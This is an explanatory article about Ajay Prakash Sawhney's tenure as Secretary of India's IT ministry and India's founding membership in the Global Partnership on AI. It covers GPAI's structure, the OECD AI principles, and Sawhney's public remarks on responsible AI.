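# Ajay Prakash Sawhney and India's Entry into the Global Partnership on AI

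## The partnership and the officials who acted for India

Ajay Prakash Sawhney is a retired Indian civil servant who was Secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the ministry's highest civil service post, from June 2017 to February 2022. In June 2020, India became one of the 15 founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international body in which governments and outside experts work together on the responsible use of AI. Sawhney is associated with India's entry because MeitY was the Indian ministry closest to that subject.

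Sawhney had a real but fairly loose connection to GPAI. He led the Indian delegation to a meeting in Paris in May 2019 at which ministers discussed the plan that became GPAI. He also spoke publicly about responsible AI around RAISE 2020, the Indian government's AI summit of October 2020. When India took over GPAI's chair in November 2022, he had been retired for almost nine months. People tend to credit a country's role in a body like GPAI to a ministry, and then to whoever was running that ministry, so it helps to know how GPAI worked and who at MeitY could commit India to anything.

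### From a study group to a partnership

GPAI began as a Canadian and French proposal to the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. The two countries called for an international study group on AI in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (7 June 2018). The group would include government experts and people from science, industry and civil society. It would have a small permanent staff and enough independence to analyse the technology and its consequences. The two governments wanted a shared reference point for research and good practice, and did not propose a regulator or a treaty.

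By December 2018 the study group had a mandate and a new name, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. According to the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would write reports at its members' request and follow work under way at the G20, the OECD and the United Nations to look for gaps.

India's involvement began on 15 May 2019, when France, then president of the G7, hosted the group's digital ministers in Paris. France had also invited Australia, Chile, India and New Zealand, which appear in the G7's *Chair's Summary* as "other democracies". Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union told France and Canada that they were interested in the panel. The United States took part in the meeting but is not on that list, though it joined in time for the launch.

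Sawhney headed the Indian delegation, according to the trade publication ElectronicsB2B (2019), which also reproduced a MeitY tweet about India's opening remarks. The remarks focused on AI for inclusive growth and the need for countries to cooperate on the problems AI brings. MeitY attributed them to India without naming a speaker, and the G7 chair likewise recorded the interest in the panel as India's. A head of delegation would usually give the opening remarks, so Sawhney probably delivered them. That does not establish whether he wrote them or had any say in the decision to express interest.

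A day later the Canadian and French ministers published a plan for the panel. It would have a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly meeting of experts, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). GPAI kept most of this structure. The accompanying draft, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), committed participants to ten shared values. Several were broad, such as innovation and growth, but the one on democracy was more specific, covering the rule of law, the free market, press freedom and room for civil society.

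The firmest Indian commitment before GPAI's launch came from Prime Minister Narendra Modi, above the level of MeitY. When he visited France in August 2019, ten months before the launch, he and President Emmanuel Macron adopted a roadmap on cybersecurity and digital technology, as PMIndia's *India-France Joint Statement on Visit of PM to France* (2019) confirms. The full text, in The Sentinel's *Indo-French Road map on Cyber security and Digital Technology*, commits both countries to taking part in the panel. It gives MeitY a coordinating role as India's point of contact for the wider digital partnership with France.

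G7 leaders took note of the plan under its new name, GPAI, at their summit in Biarritz later that month. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* describes the remaining steps. In October 2019 Macron announced that GPAI would have a secretariat at the OECD and two centres of expertise. In May 2020 the G7's science and technology ministers agreed to go ahead, with the response to COVID-19 as an early priority, and GPAI launched on 15 June 2020.

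### How GPAI worked

In GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders said they would support the "responsible and human-centric" development and use of AI, in keeping with human rights and shared democratic values, through research and applied projects. Other bodies had already written principles, and GPAI was supposed to help people apply them. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership creates no legally binding obligations, and GPAI does not draft high-level norms or work on national defence. That version dates from November 2022, after Sawhney's time, but GPAI emphasised practical projects from the start.

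GPAI had a government side and an expert side. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), updated that November, gives the clearest account of how they fitted together in Sawhney's period. The GPAI Council, the highest body, consisted of ministers or deputy ministers from every member and had the final say on strategy and on who could join. Canada chaired its first meeting, held online on 4 December 2020, according to Darpan Magazine's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* (2020).

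In Canada, a deputy minister is the top civil servant in a department, equivalent to an Indian Secretary, while in many other countries the title belongs to a junior politician. If the Canadian meaning applies here, someone of Sawhney's rank could have represented India on the Council, though this does not establish whether he did.

The Steering Committee sat below the Council and had five government seats and six non-government ones. It turned the Council's direction into work plans and set up the working groups. Governments held every seat on the Council but were one vote short of a majority on the committee. The 2022 revision gave each side six committee seats.

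The Multistakeholder Experts Group had between 100 and 150 experts. Members nominated most of them, and in 2021 GPAI accepted self-nominated experts for the first time, taking in 15. The experts volunteered for three-year terms and worked about six to eight hours a month. They sat as individuals and did not represent their employers or countries. An Indian expert in a working group therefore did not speak for India, even if the Indian government had nominated that person, and a working group's report was not Indian policy.

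The partnership had four working groups. CEIMIA, the centre of expertise in Montréal, supported the groups on responsible AI (which had a subgroup on the pandemic) and data governance. The Paris centre, run by the French research institute Inria, supported the groups on the future of work, and on innovation and commercialisation. The secretariat at the OECD served the Council and the Steering Committee, so it dealt mainly with governments.

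GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 and now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

### The OECD Recommendation and the membership test

GPAI's founders cited the values in the OECD Recommendation on AI instead of the ten values in the draft declaration. The OECD adopted the Recommendation in 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. India does not belong to the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, but as a founder of GPAI it signed up to the Recommendation's values.

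The Recommendation has two halves. The first contains five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI systems:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, which includes reducing inequality.
- Those who build and run it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, privacy and non-discrimination among them.
- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom its output harms should be able to challenge it.
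- Systems should be secure and safe throughout their working lives, with data and decisions that someone can trace afterwards.
- The people and organisations behind a system should answer for how it works.

The second half recommends that governments invest in research, build up data and digital infrastructure, make room for testing, prepare workers for change and cooperate with one another. The language is loose enough for governments with quite different policies to endorse, which is partly why "responsible AI" can mean different things depending on who is speaking.

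By November 2021 GPAI had made endorsing these values a condition of entry. A country applied with a letter of intent from a ministerial-level official or an ambassador, and confirmed that it endorsed the Recommendation. Countries that had not formally adhered to the Recommendation could instead endorse the principles annexed to GPAI's terms of reference, which in the 2022 version copy the OECD text word for word. The Steering Committee then considered the applicant's commitment to the shared values, its record of promoting responsible AI at home and abroad, and the level of AI expertise in its region. It made a recommendation, and the Council decided by a two-thirds vote.

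This procedure applied to later applicants. India and the other founders created GPAI by joint statement, before there was a Council to vote on applicants. India's place among the founders shows that it accepted the shared values and that the others wanted it there. It is not evidence that India met the 2021 test or today's stricter one, which requires formal adherence to the Recommendation and the consensus of existing members.

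### Minister, minister of state and Secretary

Three kinds of office-holder, with different powers, could represent MeitY abroad or in public. The minister is a politician who heads the ministry and answers for it in Parliament. Under the Transaction of Business Rules of 1961, which govern how the Indian government makes decisions, a ministry's business is done on the minister's authority, and larger questions go to the Cabinet or the Prime Minister. In a ministry that also has a full minister, a minister of state is a junior politician who handles the work the full minister assigns.

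The Secretary is a career official and, under the same rules, the administrative head of the department, responsible for seeing that its business is done properly. In practice, the Secretary advises the minister, runs the staff and settles many matters under delegated authority. Ministers decide whether to join an international body, but the Secretary can shape that decision, sometimes decisively, because the advice and the paperwork pass through the Secretary's office.

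Secretaries speak at conferences and to the press as part of the job, but the conduct rules for India's senior services forbid officers to criticise government policy publicly. A speech by Sawhney on AI is therefore good evidence of what the government wanted to say, but weaker evidence of his own views and no evidence that the policy was his.

The minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, represented India at a G20 digital meeting in Argentina in August 2018, according to IndBiz's *India attends G20 Digital Economy Ministerial* (2018), and at the G7's online meeting in April 2021, according to AffairsCloud's *Union Minister Ravi Shankar Prasad represents India at G-7 Digital Technology Ministerial*. The Paris meeting of May 2019, which a civil servant attended instead, looks like the exception. It fell four days before the last round of voting in India's general election, in which Prasad was a candidate,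 and that may be enough to explain his absence.

### Sawhney's career and the succession at MeitY

Sawhney trained as a mechanical engineer at IIT Delhi and joined the Indian Administrative Service, the country's senior civil service, in 1984. The service assigned him to Andhra Pradesh. He became the state's IT Secretary and helped set up the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, according to INDIAai's *Shri. Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, a profile on the government's AI portal. He later moved to the central government as president and chief executive of the National e-Governance Division, which helps MeitY put public services online. SEMICON India's *Ajay Sawhney* places that job in 2010 to 2012. His last post before MeitY was Additional Secretary, one rank below the top, in the petroleum ministry.

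The Cabinet's appointments committee named Sawhney Secretary on 21 June 2017, in a batch of senior appointments that Business Standard's *Cabinet committee appoints 12 new secretaries* (2017) reported the same day. He started the job on 23 June, according to the Secretariat's career profile, *Ajay Prakash Sawhney*. He took over from Aruna Sundararajan, who moved to the telecommunications department.

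Tech Observer's *Top IAS Alkesh Kumar Sharma is new MeitY Secretary* mistakenly gives Sawhney's retirement date as 31 March 2022. Indian Mandarins' *Appointments & recommendations (GoI)* (2022) reported the personnel department's orders on 28 February, and those orders already treat him as retired and assign his duties to K. Rajaraman, the telecommunications Secretary. Officers of his service normally retire at the end of the month in which they turn 60. Sawhney was born on 4 February 1962, so he would have been due to retire at the end of February 2022.

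Rajaraman held the post as an extra duty until the government gave Alkesh Kumar Sharma the regular appointment. The political leadership had already changed in a July 2021 reshuffle. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, who joined as minister of state in that reshuffle, represented India when it took the GPAI chair (Kamat, 2022, *India takes over as Council Chair of Global Partnership on AI*).

| Office at MeitY | Holder | Dates |
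|---|---|---|
| Minister | Ravi Shankar Prasad | until July 2021 |
| Minister | Ashwini Vaishnaw | from July 2021 |
| Minister of state | Sanjay Dhotre | May 2019 to July 2021 |
| Minister of state | Rajeev Chandrasekhar | from July 2021 |
| Secretary | Aruna Sundararajan | until June 2017 |
| Secretary | Ajay Prakash Sawhney | 23 June 2017 to 28 February 2022 |
| Secretary (additional charge) | K. Rajaraman | from 28 February 2022 |
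| Secretary | Alkesh Kumar Sharma | from later in 2022 |

AI features little in accounts of Sawhney's record. The Internet Governance Forum's admiring biography, *H.E. Mr. Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, does not mention AI or GPAI, though it credits him with work on digital payments, the Aarogya Setu and CoWIN pandemic platforms, electronics manufacturing, semiconductors, and even national strategies for blockchain and 3D printing.

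## India joins as a founding member and takes part, 2020 to early 2022

India was one of GPAI's 15 founding members when it launched on 15 June 2020, along with 13 other countries and the European Union, which was still completing its formal accession. The Indian government issued its own release the same day, reusing whole phrases from the joint statement. Its small changes to the text suggest what it wanted people in India to notice.

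### The joint statement and the Indian release

GPAI's founders had tied their joint statement to human rights, fundamental freedoms and "our shared democratic values", as set out in the OECD Recommendation.

The Indian version, the Press Information Bureau's *India joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as a founding member* (2020), keeps the line about grounding AI in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth. It omits fundamental freedoms, democratic values and the Recommendation, and mentions the OECD only as host of the secretariat. It instead describes India's national AI strategy, its national AI portal, and its use of AI in fields such as farming, health care, education and finance. According to the release, India would bring to GPAI its experience of using digital technology for inclusive growth. The release also calls the founders a "league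 of leading economies" and leaves Slovenia off its list of them.

This may not mean much. Press releases are short, this one still mentioned human rights, and a government presenting a new membership to its own public would naturally lead with growth. But many Indian readers got this version, because the news agency PTI repeated it almost line for line, as in The Tribune's *India joins GPAI as founding member*.

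India does not seem to have formally adhered to the OECD Recommendation by then. The 42 countries that did so in May 2019 were the OECD's 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. But in June 2019 India and the other G20 governments endorsed a set of AI principles that drew on the OECD's and used nearly the same wording. The GPAI founders did not mention the G20 principles.

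None of this obliged India to change a law. The founders set no deadlines, financial contributions or reporting duties. *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work*, by Soulié-Fogelman and Gagné, who co-chaired one of GPAI's working groups, calls the partnership a voluntary initiative. India's commitment was political. It had publicly endorsed a set of values, and other members could remind it of them.

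Nachiappan and Rajeev (2021), in *India, Singapore and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, described GPAI as an attempt to write global rules for governing AI, a stronger claim than any in the founding statement. They also wrote that India had little regulation at the time. An information technology act from 2000 still governed data, and a personal data protection bill was pending. Much of the data that government programmes produced was unregulated, and joining GPAI did not require India to regulate it.

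The minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, announced India's membership on Twitter. In the tweet, which the magazine Swarajya quoted, he said GPAI would promote "responsible and human-centric development and use of AI." He did not mention democratic values either.

Sawhney was Secretary at the time, and a decision like this would normally have reached him. But no known public record shows him negotiating India's entry, signing for India or sitting on the GPAI Council. The joint statement lists countries and has no individual signatures, and the Indian release names no official.

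### Why MeitY held the file

Like MeitY, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, was a candidate to handle GPAI. It had written the national AI strategy in 2018, after the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, asked it to set up a national programme. In September 2020, Rao Inderjit Singh, minister of state for planning, told Parliament that NITI Aayog's foreign partners on AI were the British business department, Japan's trade and industry ministry, a Singaporean university and the Australian Treasury. All four countries were founding members of GPAI.

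MeitY and NITI Aayog had disagreed for much of 2019 about who would run the national programme. Roychoudhury and Alawadhi called this a "long-standing tiff" in *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal* and blamed it for delaying a planned national AI centre. They reported that NITI Aayog had asked for Rs 7,500 crore over three years.

The finance ministry's expenditure committee cleared Rs 7,000 crore (roughly a billion US dollars at the time), according to Analytics India Magazine's *Will Another Committee Bring Clarity To India's AI Strategy?*. NITI Aayog wanted to spend it on five centres of research excellence, 20 institutes for applied AI and a cloud computing platform. MeitY separately asked the same committee for Rs 400 crore to fund the national centre, a web portal and projects in health and education.

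At a meeting between ministries that August, MeitY officials complained that the two plans overlapped and asked the finance ministry to step in. A senior NITI Aayog official denied any differences, according to Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY's Conflict Over AI Mission*. That denial is hard to reconcile with the government's decision in October 2019 to set up a four-member committee to remove the duplication and settle each agency's role. K. VijayRaghavan, the government's principal scientific adviser, chaired it. The other members were the chief executive of NITI Aayog and the Secretaries of MeitY and the science and technology department.

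Sawhney held the MeitY post, so the fourth seat was his, although the press reports give only the office. The seat is good evidence that he was involved in national AI policy before GPAI's launch. But the committee dealt with budgets and the division of work within India, and nothing in the reports connects it to GPAI.

MeitY seems to have gained the lead over NITI Aayog. By 17 September 2020 it was steering the draft cabinet note on how to carry out the national strategy, according to the Rajya Sabha's *National strategy on artificial intelligence* (2020), the parliamentary record of Singh's answer. Ministers base their decisions on cabinet notes, so the ministry that drafts one has a good deal of influence. Singh was answering for NITI Aayog's work, which makes his statement more convincing than the same claim from MeitY would be. MeitY also reportedly got approval to run the national programme,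 with NITI Aayog helping to plan it (Indian Infrastructure, *MeitY gets go-ahead to implement National AI Mission*).

But the government was examining that note three months after India joined GPAI, so MeitY's domestic victory probably does not explain why it was responsible for GPAI. A simpler explanation is that MeitY was already doing related international work. It had represented India at the Paris meeting in May 2019, and that August's roadmap with France made it India's contact point for the digital partnership, both before the committee existed. The June 2020 release credited India with work from both sides of the dispute: a strategy, which was NITI Aayog's, and a portal, which was MeitY's.

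### GPAI as a counter to China

Some observers saw GPAI as a group of countries worried about China. The Quint's *India Joins US, EU in Global AI Group* presented it this way in its headline and noted that China was not among the founders.

The best evidence for this reading came from Washington. The United States was the last G7 country to join, because the Trump administration was sceptical of AI regulation and of multilateral projects in general. Michael Kratsios, the US government's chief technology officer, said the Chinese government had "twisted AI" in ways that conflicted with the values of the US and its allies. *Global Panel for Responsible AI* reported that he also wanted AI to serve democratic interests over authoritarian ones, and interpreted this as a reference to China.

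Nachiappan and Rajeev took a milder view, seeing GPAI as one of several coalitions forming as technology drove the US and China apart. Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, made a similar point without basing it on China. They saw an AI framework taking shape among like-minded democracies that were willing to look beyond the West.

The founding statement does not mention China. Its closest reference is the phrase about democratic values, which Beijing would have found awkward to sign. The founders also invited "other interested countries" to work with them. The text is consistent with Kratsios's view but does not commit the other founders to it.

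India's own statements lend less support to that view, since neither the release nor Prasad's tweet used the democratic language. Indian and Chinese troops fought a deadly clash in the Galwan Valley on the night of the launch, which may have affected how Indians received the news. The clash cannot explain India's decision to join, because Modi had committed India to the project ten months earlier.

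Some people in India wanted the government to make more of its democratic credentials. A NITI Aayog draft on responsible AI based its principles on the fundamental rights in India's constitution. In its comments on the draft, the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, argued that this approach could strengthen India's position in GPAI and set it apart from countries with authoritarian ideas about technology.

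India also gave the partnership a claim to be global. Soulié-Fogelman and Gagné put the population of the founding members at 2.5 billion, and more than half of those people lived in India.

### Indian experts in the working groups

For the period up to early 2022, the evidence indicates that India filled its seats in GPAI's working groups but led little of the work. This is a more modest role than the "substantial contribution" to GPAI's aims that the government's Digital India site later credited to India in *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*.

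By November 2020, at least eight of GPAI's experts were from India, including the two listed in GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020).

| Group | Experts | Indian members | Leading role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 30 | Partha Pratim Chakrabarti (IIT Kharagpur), Rajeev Sangal (IIIT Hyderabad) | None |
| Pandemic response (subgroup) | 21 | Anurag Agrawal (Council of Scientific and Industrial Research), Amrutur Bharadwaj (Indian Institute of Science) | None |
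| Data governance | 27 | P. J. Narayanan (IIIT Hyderabad), V. Kamakoti (IIT Madras) | Narayanan, on a project steering committee |
| Future of work | 27 | Uday B. Desai (IIT Hyderabad), Ajay Shah (National Institute of Public Finance and Policy) | Desai, head of a sub-group |

The remaining group, on innovation and commercialisation, very likely had Indian members too, since it had 30 experts from 15 countries, according to GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020).

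Two experts per group looks like a standard allotment. The membership list in GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) has exactly two people each from 11 countries, including the United States and Slovenia. India's numbers therefore show that it filled its places, but are little evidence of how enthusiastic it was.

Narayanan sat on the seven-person committee that oversaw a study of how AI developers use data. A team led by the University of Edinburgh carried out the study and recommended better documentation of datasets, work to fill gaps in important fields, and research into the obstacles to sharing data across borders.

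Desai, a former director of IIT Hyderabad, headed the sub-group designing a "living lab", a mostly online space for comparing experiments with AI in the workplace, with some physical labs attached. The living lab was still at the concept stage that November, according to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020). Desai also worked on human-machine collaboration. Shah is listed as a member of the working group but not of any of its six sub-groups.

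Chakrabarti and Sangal were not among the nine volunteers who supervised the responsible AI group's first project, a review of existing initiatives. Agrawal and Bharadwaj were not on the eight-person committee behind the pandemic subgroup's survey of AI tools for COVID-19, according to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020). None of the ten co-chairs across the five groups came from India.

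All eight Indian experts worked at universities or public research bodies, and none at a company, a civil society group or MeitY. Two were from IIIT Hyderabad, which Sawhney had helped set up when he was a state official. The institute is well known for computer science, so this may be a coincidence. There is no published account of who in the Indian government chose the experts.

An official below Sawhney's rank seems to have handled at least some of MeitY's public discussion of GPAI. On 30 September 2020, research institutes in Singapore and New Delhi held an online roundtable on the two countries' part in GPAI. MeitY's participant was Saurabh Gaur, a joint secretary, two ranks below Secretary. This is thin evidence, because it is only one event and it took place days before the government's own AI summit.

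GPAI itself got little attention at the roundtable. Most of the discussion was about problems within India, above all that the country produces a great deal of data but little of it is clean and labelled well enough for building AI. The organisers set aside the last 15 minutes of the two-hour session for recommendations on how GPAI and global norms could guide AI development.

### The Montreal and Paris summits

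GPAI held its first summit online on 3 and 4 December 2020, with Montreal as the nominal host. More than 200 experts took part, along with 14 participants of ministerial rank from nine countries, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. At least five of the 14 founding countries therefore had no one of that rank there, and India may have been one of them. The highlights on GPAI's page for the event feature the Canadian prime minister, the French president and the Canadian minister who chaired the Council, but no Indian speaker.

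At the second summit, in Paris in November 2021, Canada handed the chair to France. Representatives of 18 member countries and the European Union attended, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021). That was probably every member country, since 14 had founded the partnership and four had joined in December 2020. India was therefore almost certainly represented, but the Canadian government named only its own minister and the French one. Ashwini Vaishnaw, who had replaced Prasad in July, could have spoken for India. So could Sawhney, who had just over three months left as Secretary, or a more junior official.

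The work GPAI presented in Paris included a larger Indian contribution than the previous year's. Narayanan and Kamakoti were still in the data governance group, which had commissioned the Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru, to study data trusts. In a data trust, people pool the rights over their data and a trustee manages those rights for them.

Aapti and the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, surveyed 45 organisations and individual researchers working on such schemes. They found plenty of optimism, many doubts about how to run a trust in practice, and pilot projects that seemed to come mostly from Europe and North America. Aapti also compared the law in 11 jurisdictions and concluded that a data trust needs three legal foundations: a trustee's duty to act in the members' interests, enforceable rights over data, and agreements for sharing it.

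Aapti was working for GPAI and did not represent the Indian government. GPAI's Montreal centre provided the seed money for the project, and the British government's Office for AI provided further funding, according to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2021).

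## What Sawhney said about responsible AI

Sawhney's known remarks on AI are brief and optimistic. They cover what AI could do for India and who should benefit from it. No known public statement of his deals with GPAI, regulation, biased systems or safety, but nobody seems to have published his full remarks from several events where he spoke.

### From the 2018 workshop to the summit announcement

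The earliest remarks come from a workshop on AI in government on 18 January 2018, about seven months after Sawhney became Secretary. Prasad chaired it, and officials, academics and companies such as Google and Microsoft took part. According to Philip's paraphrase in *Deliberation on AI in Governance*, Sawhney stressed AI's importance for economic growth and for solving India's social problems, and said the country needed a national framework for AI research involving industry, universities and government.

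MeitY formed four committees on AI that year, including one on legal, regulatory, ethical and cybersecurity problems, according to The Week. So under Sawhney the ministry was looking at the risks of AI, even if he did not talk about them in public.

His next known remarks came on 26 February 2020, when MeitY announced RAISE 2020 at an industry consultation in Delhi. Sawhney chaired the meeting with five other officials (National e-Governance Division, 2020), and the guests came from India's main business associations and companies such as Intel and Oracle. He told them that a data-rich country like India could become "the world's leading AI laboratory" and eventually change lives elsewhere, according to India Education Diary's *Government of India announces Maiden Summit on Artificial Intelligence*.

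This was a pitch to companies that might build AI in India. Sawhney presumably meant that India had enough data to develop systems that other countries would use. But the laboratory comparison also implies that Indians would be test subjects, and Parliament had not yet passed the data protection bill. The published quotation does not mention privacy or consent.

Abhishek Singh, who ran the National e-Governance Division, explained the summit's name. He said the organisers wanted to use responsible AI practices to help "the masses", and that the summit would make people more aware of the need to develop AI ethically.

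The name was public almost four months before GPAI launched, so India did not get the phrase "responsible AI" from its membership. The idea was probably even older in Indian policy. In an introduction to Satish and Syal's *Approach Document for India* (2021), NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, wrote that the 2018 national strategy had already stressed responsible use. Indian officials could also have picked up the language abroad, for instance at the Paris meeting of May 2019.

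Sawhney spoke about the summit again in the official release of 24 September 2020 for the press and the public. He called AI "a catalyst across industries" that could speed up development, according to the Embassy of India, Cairo's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi to inaugurate the summit* (2020). He then named ten of the summit's tracks, including health, farming, financial technology and the future of work, with responsible AI listed last.

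In both quotations, "responsible AI" is part of a name, the summit's in February and a track's in September. Sawhney is not known to have explained what he thought the phrase meant.

### RAISE 2020

The organisers had planned a start-up contest followed by a two-day summit in New Delhi on 11 and 12 April. The National e-Governance Division gave the dates as 10 to 12 April, probably because it counted the contest. India went into lockdown in late March, and the summit eventually took place online from 5 to 9 October. MeitY and NITI Aayog ran it together, a year after their dispute over the national AI programme.

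The event had 48 sessions, 85 hours of discussion and 320 speakers from 21 countries, according to IndiaAI's *How MeitY spearheaded India's AI ambitions in 2020*. Nearly 80,000 people registered and about 40,000 took part through the event's own platform, while others watched on social media. In their release for the last day, published in India Education Diary as *India startups leading movement on AI innovations to create solutions*, the organisers blurred the distinction between registering and taking part by writing that more than 79,000 people had "participated".

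Sawhney appeared throughout the week. The official agenda on IndiaAI lists him for a two-minute vote of thanks after Modi's opening speech, a half-hour conversation on the second day and ten minutes in the closing session. He also gave a talk on the opening night, according to Elets eGov's *RAISE 2020*, sat on the panel for the start-up contest, and joined Kant and a computer scientist for a discussion of India's AI roadmap.

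The summit did hold sessions on harder subjects, including regulation, AI systems that can explain their decisions, building ethics into a system's design, and, on 7 October, a "vision for GPAI". The agenda does not list the speakers for these sessions, and no known account places Sawhney at any of them.

On 6 October, Sawhney spoke with Noshir Kaka, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, about using AI to build public digital platforms. These are shared systems, like India's digital identity and payments networks, that many services can use. Kaka said AI and data could add $500 billion in value to India's economy within four to five years. Sawhney replied that the government was well advanced in planning a platform for agriculture. He said AI services should "reach the last man in the queue" and that farmers, students, health workers and ordinary people should all benefit, according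 to India Education Diary's *Experts discuss advancements in AI, its role in driving social impact*.

This answer is probably the best evidence of what Sawhney cared about, because replying to someone leaves more room for his own emphasis than a press release does. It also fits a career spent putting public services online, but the quotation comes from the organisers' account of the day.

Analytics India Magazine's *Raise 2020* collected three more of Sawhney's remarks without saying which sessions they came from. He hoped the summit would start India on the way to becoming a "data-driven society" that used AI for social good. He said India could contribute both a lot of data and "diverse data", and that it had both problems to solve and the ability to solve them. Learning from data about a wider range of people can make an AI system less biased, but Sawhney presented diverse data as something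 India could offer the world.

A month later, on 6 November 2020, he spoke with Anant Maheshwari, the president of Microsoft India, at a Microsoft event for public officials and industry. Sawhney said the government should let companies and start-ups build their own services on its digital platforms "in a fair and trustworthy manner" rather than work alone, according to Microsoft's *Government leaders share their vision on the next frontier of tech innovation* (2020).

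Those words come closest to the usual language of responsible AI, but he was talking about how businesses would join and use the platforms. He did not say that an AI system should treat people fairly or that anyone should check whether it did. His host, Microsoft, sells cloud and AI services to governments, so his offer to work with private companies suited the occasion.

There is no known statement by Sawhney on responsible AI from his remaining 15 months or so in office.

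### A line that several people used

The "laboratory" remark is Sawhney's most striking one, but it was not his alone. Versions of it kept appearing in the publicity for RAISE.

| Date in 2020 | Speaker | Wording | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Sawhney | "the world's leading AI laboratory" | India Education Diary |
| 24 September | Kant | "the AI laboratory of the world" | Embassy of India, Cairo |
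| 5 October | None named | "the AI laboratory of the world" | Elets eGov |
| 6 October | None named | "the AI garage of the world" | India Education Diary |
| 9 October | None named | "the AI laboratory of the world" | India Education Diary |

Kant's September statement shares more than this one phrase with Sawhney's. In February, Sawhney had said that India's "data-rich environment" could "eventually transform lives globally". Kant used both expressions, but he described the data-rich environment as something the summit would help to create. Two officials from different organisations are unlikely to have chosen the same wording by chance. Probably someone reused the February text or the same people drafted both statements.

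Sawhney's version was the earliest of these five, but he may not have written it. He introduced it with "In our opinion", which suggests he was speaking for the ministry.

Kant's later writing is another reason not to treat Sawhney's cheerful quotations as strong evidence that he was unconcerned about the risks of AI. In 2020 Kant was as upbeat as Sawhney. Less than a year later, he signed the introduction to NITI Aayog's paper, which discusses biased data, systems whose workings nobody can see, and deepfakes. He may have changed his mind, but more likely a summit announcement and a policy paper called for different things.

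### What Modi and Prasad said about harm

Modi and Prasad both talked about harm that October, so the government was not avoiding the subject.

Modi told the summit that people would trust AI only if algorithms were transparent and someone was accountable for them. He called for protection against the "weaponisation" of AI by non-state actors, and said human intelligence should stay a few steps ahead of the technology. He did not mention possible misuse of AI by governments. The full speech is in the Embassy of India, Cairo's *Text of PM’s address at the inauguration* (2020).

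He also suggested that parents, teachers and friends keep a record of each child until adulthood, so that a system could produce a report on the child's aptitudes. He thought governments and businesses would find this useful, and said nothing about privacy. The Prime Minister's Office's official summary, *India to become global hub for Artificial Intelligence*, includes the warning about weaponisation but leaves out this proposal.

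Prasad was more specific. In his signed article *AI*, published just before the summit, he wrote that algorithms must be free of bias and that face recognition must not discriminate by race or ethnicity. He discussed job losses and the misuse of personal data, and pointed to the data protection bill as part of the answer. He also mentioned that India was a founding member of GPAI, which Sawhney is not known to have done.

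Some of Prasad's concerns were political. He did not want news and social media systems to favour any ideology, and he blamed "rogue elements" using technology across borders for disruption during India's citizenship law protests and the Delhi riots. But he also described ways an AI system could treat someone unfairly, which Sawhney did not do in his known remarks.

The comparison is a little unfair to Sawhney. Prasad had a whole article and Modi had a 15-minute slot, while most of what survives of Sawhney's remarks is a few sentences that a press office or journalist chose. Officials also often help draft ministers' articles, so Sawhney's ministry may have worked on Prasad's.

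Sawhney's remarks fit the first of the OECD's five principles, on benefiting people. He is not on record discussing how to put any of the other four into practice.

### More specific policies, from 2021 to 2026

More detailed official work had begun before RAISE. NITI Aayog's *Working Document* (2020), a draft on responsible AI, was ready for an expert consultation on 21 July and open for comments until 20 August. In February 2021, NITI Aayog published seven principles covering safety, equality, non-discrimination, privacy, transparency, accountability and the protection of "positive human values".

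In their follow-up that August, Satish and Syal proposed a way to apply the principles. Regulation would become stricter as the risk of harm increased. Companies could regulate themselves where the risk was low, while regulators could try out riskier systems under controlled conditions. An independent Council for Ethics and Technology would advise regulators, and anyone selling AI to the government would have to follow responsible AI practices.

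The paper also raises a problem for Sawhney's hope of reaching the last man in the queue. A system that is accurate overall can still wrongly deny some people the services the state owes them. For someone who depends on a public benefit, such a mistake could be worse than having no AI at all.

Satish and Syal described the principles as compatible with GPAI's and thanked MeitY, among other government bodies, for its input. Sawhney was still Secretary, but they named no MeitY official, so it is unclear whether he contributed.

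MeitY published its own India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, more than three and a half years after Sawhney retired. They contain seven principles, recommendations under six headings, a timetable for action and practical advice for companies and regulators, according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who had advised on the 2021 paper, chaired the drafting committee, and Singh, who had explained the RAISE name in 2020, was a member.

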